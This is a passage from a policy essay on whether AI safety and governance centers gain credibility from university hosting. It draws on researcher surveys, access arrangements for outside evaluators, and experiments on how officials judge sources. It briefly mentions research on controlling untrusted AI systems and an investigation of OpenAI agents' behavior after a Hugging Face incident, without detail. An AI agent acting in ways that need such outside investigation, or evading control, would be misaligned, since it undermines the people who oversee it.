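MIRI and METR have the same legal form but very different research records. Redwood's record differs from both, as its researchers presented their main paper on controlling untrusted AI systems at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. Each group could choose its own audience because it was freestanding. A donor can learn more from a group's plans and past work than from its legal form.

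### A survey of machine-learning researchers

Citations and use by companies are indirect signs of respect. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers directly whom they trusted. In September and October 2019 they emailed the survey to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of it.

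The question asked respondents to suppose that certain organizations could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted each one to do so "in the best interests of the public". Ratings ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each respondent rated five organizations drawn at random from a longer list, so most organizations received only about 100 to 130 ratings. The table shows a selection of the results.

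| Organization | Mean trust (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations, such as AAAI | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental AI research organization, similar to CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |

AAAI is a scientific society for AI researchers, and the Partnership on AI is a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups. The survey's list did not include universities or any research center like CHAI or METR, so it cannot show whether machine-learning researchers trust a university-hosted center more than a freestanding nonprofit.

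OpenAI's score doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but it had announced a move to a part-commercial structure six months before the survey, and it was developing advanced AI itself, which CHAI and METR don't do. The high score for scientific organizations is more relevant because it suggests that researchers favor bodies independent of companies and governments, and university-hosted and freestanding centers can both claim that independence.

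In a 2018 survey that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, 2,000 US adults gave university researchers an average score of 1.56 and nonprofits such as OpenAI 1.44. The difference is small, and most of the people surveyed don't read machine-learning papers.

Trusting an organization to shape AI in the public interest is also different from respecting its research. A researcher could admire CHAI's mathematics without wanting CHAI to have any power. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia (80 percent compared with 68 percent), so they might have favored universities if the list had included any.

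The survey is more useful for judging the standing of AI safety as a subject. Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted it to have higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016, the year CHAI opened. The two surveys used different definitions of AI safety, which may explain part of the increase. In a larger 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the share was about 70 percent. The increase is consistent with Open Philanthropy's hope that an academic center would give the subject a secure place in the field, but companies, nonprofits and rapid progress in AI could also have caused it.

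### What companies let outsiders see

A center's standing also affects what it can study, because companies decide which outsiders may examine their unreleased models. Until recently, testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). However, OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes as outside testers, but no university.

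METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports went beyond testing models. For one review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

The best-documented case of access followed a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 that limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They took no payment. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent a total of six days there.

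OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, including the agents' written reasoning, and roughly 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model to analyze the data. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

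The investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how the behavior had arisen in training. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

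In September, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators much more access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the promised access as employee-like and covering training, testing and deployment. On October 15, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

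Anthropic pays Accenture, with which it already had a business partnership, while nonprofits discussing pilot projects would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Self-funding protects the nonprofits' independence from the company but makes them more dependent on donors.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they provided less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to provide.

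Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

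This rule gives OpenAI some control over evidence from its staff, who may also be nervous about talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

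### Whether a university center could accept the same terms

No university center appears to have tested these terms, so any answer has to rely on how universities usually handle contracts. Time would have been the first obstacle in August. The investigators reached their agreement 16 days after the last events they were to study and published their report four weeks later. A university could easily have spent those six weeks negotiating confidentiality and ownership of the results, though one that already had an agreement with OpenAI might have kept up.

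Universities would have found the right to redact harder to accept, because they resist company vetoes. They commonly give a company a fixed period to check a draft for its confidential information. But almost everything the investigators learned came from non-public data, so OpenAI's right to remove such information was in principle close to a veto, even if OpenAI used it sparingly.

Strauss and colleagues note that universities' partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval for publication. Apollo's later agreement should be easier for a university to sign than the August one, because it does not let OpenAI suppress a finding just for being unfavorable.

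Confidential work could also count for less in an academic career. Zhang and colleagues found that most machine-learning researchers thought authors should almost always share their methods and results, but saw sharing code and training data as desirable rather than essential. A report could still meet that standard without releasing its data if it explained its methods well. But a doctoral student would be taking a risk by basing a thesis on evidence that a company might not let examiners see.

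Staffing matters more for the new long assignments than it did in August. A professor could join a six-day unpaid investigation during the summer, perhaps under a personal confidentiality agreement if the university allowed it, but few professors could spend four months inside a company during term. A university center with full-time staff, such as CSET, could send a team if it hired people with the right technical skills and its university approved the contract in time.

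Transluce gives university researchers another way to work with a company's internal material. Its chief executive, Steinhardt, is also a Berkeley professor, and he can work with OpenAI's material through the nonprofit without Berkeley having to sign OpenAI's agreement.

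## Credibility with policymakers

Policy centers such as CSET mostly need to convince government officials. Officials receive reports from universities, think tanks, companies and campaign groups, often on subjects they don't know well, and they rarely have time to check the methods. Looking at who published a report is one of the quickest ways to judge it. If officials trust universities more, they could take a report from CSET, a university center, more seriously than one with the same findings from a freestanding nonprofit.

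### Doberstein's experiments

Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, ran an experiment on policy analysts in the provincial government. He tested for a source effect, a change in how credible a text seems when only the named author or institution differs.

The analysts read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples share their income to pay less tax. They rated each summary on a four-point scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible". For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly switched the listed authors but kept the text the same (*Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, 2017).

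One summary came from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, and analysts who knew this gave it the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts. When it was attributed to University of Toronto academics instead, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300 percent, according to Doberstein's own account in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* When a paper by Toronto economists was attributed to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 percent.

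Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 20 out of 100 analysts would call a text at least somewhat credible. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A 300 percent increase multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, so 50 of the 100 analysts would now call the text credible. In the other direction, suppose 80 out of 100 analysts would call a text credible, which is odds of 4. A 68 percent cut leaves odds of 1.28, or about 56 analysts. (The starting numbers are illustrative.)

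The switch from the Fraser Institute to Toronto nearly quadrupled the odds, and the switch from Toronto to the left-leaning think tank cut them to about a third. Analysts therefore discounted left- and right-leaning think tanks by roughly the same amount, at least for these two texts. On average, they trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress.

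Doberstein repeated the experiment in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, and *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports that the findings held up. Across the four provinces, 701 analysts took part, according to his conference paper *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016).

In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), he worried that the results showed officials "giving academics a free pass", even though academics also have biases and may not publish awkward results. But he thought most think tank reports were advocacy, so some of the skepticism was sensible. Officials with limited time may be right to discount an organization that always reaches the same conclusion.

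The experiments are the best evidence for a university host, but they don't apply directly to AI centers. Replacing the Fraser Institute with the University of Toronto as the source adds a university affiliation but also removes a known political leaning. The replication confirmed that analysts trusted more ideological sources much less, so the leaning probably explains part of the effect. GovAI is not known as left-wing or right-wing, so lacking a university host might hurt its credibility much less than the experiments suggest.

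CSET is both a think tank and part of Georgetown University, a combination that Doberstein did not test. An official who sees its reports might associate them with the university's professors or with other Washington think tanks.

Canadian officials may also be less used to think tanks than American officials are. Abelson and Carberry (2009) argued that Canadian think tanks have had a fairly modest role in policymaking compared with American ones. Canada has about 100 think tanks and the United States nearly 2,000, according to University Affairs' *Think tanks fill an important niche within Canada's public policy landscape*. American officials deal with think tanks regularly and may have learned to tell them apart.

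Rating a stranger's short summary also differs from making a decision. A congressional aide may have met the author several times, and may care most about getting an answer by tomorrow. A better test for AI centers would give congressional staff the same brief, for example on chip exports, under four labels: Georgetown University, CSET, "CSET at Georgetown" and GovAI. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

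### Whether the label works for both parties

Republican and Democratic officials may value a university's name differently. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), a draft of a study that *Science* published in 2025, examines which scientific papers American policy documents cite. It covers 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearings and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning.

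Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. When Democrats took control of a committee from Republicans, it cited science an average of 188 more times in the next Congress. This comparison is stronger than the first because the committee's subject stays much the same.

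The researchers also surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including public servants.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust scientists completely or partially to produce unbiased, accurate knowledge | 96.0% | 63.7% |
| Trust them completely to do so | 44.1% | 9.9% |
| Rate the National Academies (which advise the government on science) as very trustworthy | 61.2% | 22.8% |

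If officials think of a university's staff as scientists, the university's name should help more with Democrats than with Republicans. The size of that difference is unknown because the questions were about scientists and scientific organizations rather than universities. The choice of host should depend on how much more officials in each party trust a university than a nonprofit. A Republican official who distrusts universities may distrust a nonprofit with a Silicon Valley donor just as much, in which case the choice of host would not affect that official's trust in the center.

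The citation counts don't separate university-hosted centers from freestanding ones either, because a journal article counts as a scientific paper whether a GovAI researcher or a Georgetown professor wrote it.

The subject of a paper seems to affect whether both parties will use it. Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare* describes a follow-up study in PNAS, which found that of the papers that either side cited, 6.7 percent were cited by both. These papers were common in economics, regulation and healthcare and rare on climate, race and gender. Nearly 70 percent of them were among the most-cited 5 percent of papers in their field and year, compared with about 55 percent of the papers that only one side cited. A center that wants readers in both parties may therefore gain more from a few excellent papers on a subject that is not yet partisan than from its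 choice of host.

Some AI questions are still bipartisan. In 2025 the offices of Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, together drafted letters of concern about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. But AI regulation has become more partisan since 2023, and a research center can't do much about that.

Public opinion once slightly favored universities. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports the results of the 2018 US survey that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. Half of the public had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, compared with 49 percent for the US military and slightly less for nonprofits such as OpenAI. Zhang and Dafoe worked at GovAI, then still at Oxford, and Good Ventures helped pay for the research. The researchers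 and their funder both had an interest in the question, though this does not make the figures wrong.

The survey is now mainly of historical value, because public opinion of universities has changed a lot and OpenAI is no longer a typical nonprofit. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education fell from 57 percent in 2015 to 36 percent in 2024. It rose to 42 percent in 2025, with 61 percent among Democrats and 26 percent among Republicans. Gallup asked about higher education in general, so the answers also reflect views on tuition and campus politics, but a university's name probably reassures Republican voters less than it did ten years ago.

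### What the centers have done in government

In September 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard testimony on AI risks from Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, and Jeff Alstott of RAND. RAND is a freestanding nonprofit that has done research for the US government since the 1940s. Republican senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Witnesses evidently did not need a university affiliation to be invited to the hearing or to impress a Republican senator.

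Toner testified to another Senate subcommittee a year later. She worked at CSET, but she had also been on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman, and the hearing was about the views of AI company insiders. Counting testimony by CSET staff would attribute this invitation to CSET, although the subcommittee might have invited her wherever she worked.

Official documents cite CSET. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, used several CSET papers in its 2021 final report. By the time of its second large grant that year, CSET had produced over 120 reports on subjects including military AI and robotics patents. No public count appears to compare citations of CSET with those of GovAI or RAND.

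CSET's clearest influence came through its former staff in the White House. Saif Khan had written about the chip supply chain at CSET before he joined the administration. Semafor described Ben Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

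RAND researchers helped with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and Politico reported that they had supplied substantial written drafts. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Jason Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, had "no role" in crafting the order, but that researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this influence did not last long.

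Some of this work leaves few public traces and would not appear in counts of reports and testimony. In April 2023 Alstott told contacts that he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* includes RAND's explanation that the document was not yet final.

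GovAI's record is strongest in Europe. Markus Anderljung, a GovAI researcher, was a vice-chair of one of the expert groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Jade Leung, who helped build GovAI at Oxford, later became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. She had worked at OpenAI in between, so GovAI deserves only part of the credit for her appointments.

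The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a small Washington think tank that began in 2023 inside Rethink Priorities, a research charity. In 2024 it published a report on how to verify the location of advanced chips to make smuggling harder. The next year, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such verification. Other think tanks had proposed similar ideas, so the IAPS report's influence is unclear. Still, IAPS was working on the question before the bill was introduced, despite having no university affiliation and a very short record.

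| Organization | Host | Main base | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Georgetown University | Washington | More than $100 million for 2019 to 2025 |
| GovAI | Freestanding | London | $11.9 million spent in 2025 |
| IAPS | Freestanding | Washington | Much less than CSET |
| RAND | Freestanding | California, with a large office near Washington | Several hundred million dollars a year, much of it from government |

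### Host, location, director and budget

Location probably explains part of CSET's advantage over GovAI in the United States. Researchers in Washington can brief aides at short notice and meet officials at events. IAPS and RAND's Washington-area staff can do the same without a university. CSET has both the location and a university, Georgetown, so its record doesn't show which one helped. Berkeley is at least as famous as Georgetown in computer science, but its center, CHAI, is about 2,400 miles from Congress and has no comparable record of placing staff in government.

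Matheny's career makes it a little easier to separate the director's influence from the host's. After working in the White House, he took over RAND in 2022. He testified to the House science committee while there, and RAND's AI work became prominent within a year of his arrival. His reputation therefore seems to have been just as useful without a university. But RAND had long been famous and could reassure officials in the same way as Georgetown, so a new nonprofit under Matheny would have been a better test.

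CSET's average annual funding was not far above what GovAI spent in 2025. The Hoya reported that the 2021 grant would sustain CSET through 2025, and more than $100 million over seven years is a little over $14 million a year. The two centers differed more in timing. CSET could hire dozens of people in 2019 and 2020, when few other groups in Washington had staff who understood AI, while GovAI reached a similar scale after many competitors had appeared. Murdick told The Hoya that the money let his staff spend enough time on a problem to find insights that were "not easily available", though any host could offer staff that time if a donor paid for it.

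The value of a university's name should also decline as officials get to know a center. For example, if an official gives the name as much weight as five of the center's reports, the name accounts for all of the official's judgment at first, half after five reports and a fifth after 20. These numbers are only illustrative, but the decline fits Toner's account of Georgetown's help in CSET's first months.

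A political transition replaces thousands of officials at once, so a center can lose credibility quickly and have to introduce itself again. Affiliation with a familiar university makes that easier, provided the new officials think well of universities. The loss may be slower in Congress, where many aides leave within a few years and their successors have read nothing by the center.

### Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence

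In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit to which it had given nearly $3 million for the first fellows. The article also covered Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, a freestanding Washington think tank. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the report for Fortune, described the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

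Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the funder was drawing attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Venkatasubramanian added that Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest, so focusing on the wrong subject would waste that chance.

The other complaint concerned Open Philanthropy's financial ties to AI companies. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Some of the experts it funded favored licenses for advanced AI, which critics said would protect the leading companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on subjects in which their funder had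 an interest.

Open Philanthropy replied that the proposed rules would burden the largest companies most, because smaller developers were not building such dangerous systems. Its spokesperson also said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy, and he later moved his stake to his charity. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it.

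Horizon said it did not screen fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. RAND said strict rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, and the Center for a New American Security said it took no institutional positions.

These replies address donor interference better than they address donors' selection of researchers. Even if every researcher writes what they believe and no donor comments on a draft, a large donor can still change the debate by choosing which researchers can afford to work in Washington full time. A university's academic freedom rules protect the researchers it already employs, but they do not create jobs for people whose subjects have no donor. Defenders can reply that this is true of all philanthropy, and that companies would have filled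 the gap in expertise if nobody else had.

Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that some RAND employees also worried that RAND had become a vehicle for the ideas of effective altruism after it accepted Open Philanthropy's money. RAND's many other funders and decades of experience with sensitive clients did not prevent this suspicion.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the criticism in September 2024, when he sent RAND a letter demanding documents about its part in the executive order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony, and he linked the order to what he called a censorship campaign. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money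 came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Whether Georgetown's name protected CSET

Politico named CSET alongside the two freestanding think tanks and treated all three much the same. It reported the size of CSET's grants and said that Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of the center's money. CSET's dependence on one donor was easier to attack than RAND's, despite CSET's affiliation with Georgetown.

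An April 2026 article in the Washington Examiner is an even clearer example. It said some people considered the arrangement for Buchanan a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all of CSET's funding and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The headline called CSET a "tech-connected nonprofit" and left out Georgetown. But the article added that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean the donors had dictated his opinions.

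Buchanan cited his university post in his defense. He said he had taken leave from his professorship, followed all legal and ethics rules, and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said Congress had passed the personnel law to bring "technical academics" into government. An employee of a freestanding think tank could not have made quite the same defense. The defense probably helped him, but the newspaper still published the story.

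Cruz sent his 2024 letter to RAND, which had helped with the executive order and was a more obvious target than Georgetown. His choice is therefore weak evidence that the university protected CSET. Cruz also wrote to federal agencies about their use of the personnel law under which Georgetown had lent Buchanan to the White House.

Horizon, a freestanding nonprofit, has faced the same kind of criticism for longer. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at CSET. It also reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited some fellows. Offices in both parties were evidently willing to accept help from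 a nonprofit that journalists had linked to a controversial donor, perhaps because free skilled staff matter more to a busy office than the nonprofit's reputation.

University centers outside AI have also faced partisan suspicion. A Republican Senate source told the Washington Reporter that colleagues should throw away recommendations from the Yale Budget Lab, which studies taxes and spending, because former Biden advisers ran it. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of what Republicans think in general. But the complaint was about the staff's careers, and CSET is open to the same complaint when its former employees have held senior posts under one president.

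Donors could reduce some of this criticism at either kind of center. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". A center could name its main funder on the front of each report and tell an office who pays a fellow's salary. It could also look for donors with different politics, though few such donors have been willing to fund a whole center.

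Access to government can also depend more on politics than on a center's own actions. In July 2025 the Defense Department said it would stop taking part in events with think tanks that put "America last", according to The Signal's *A 'known unknown'* (2025). It said it did not want to lend its name to groups that opposed the administration's values. The Trump administration was also in open conflict with several universities at the time. Defense officials are among the most important readers of CSET's work on China's military.
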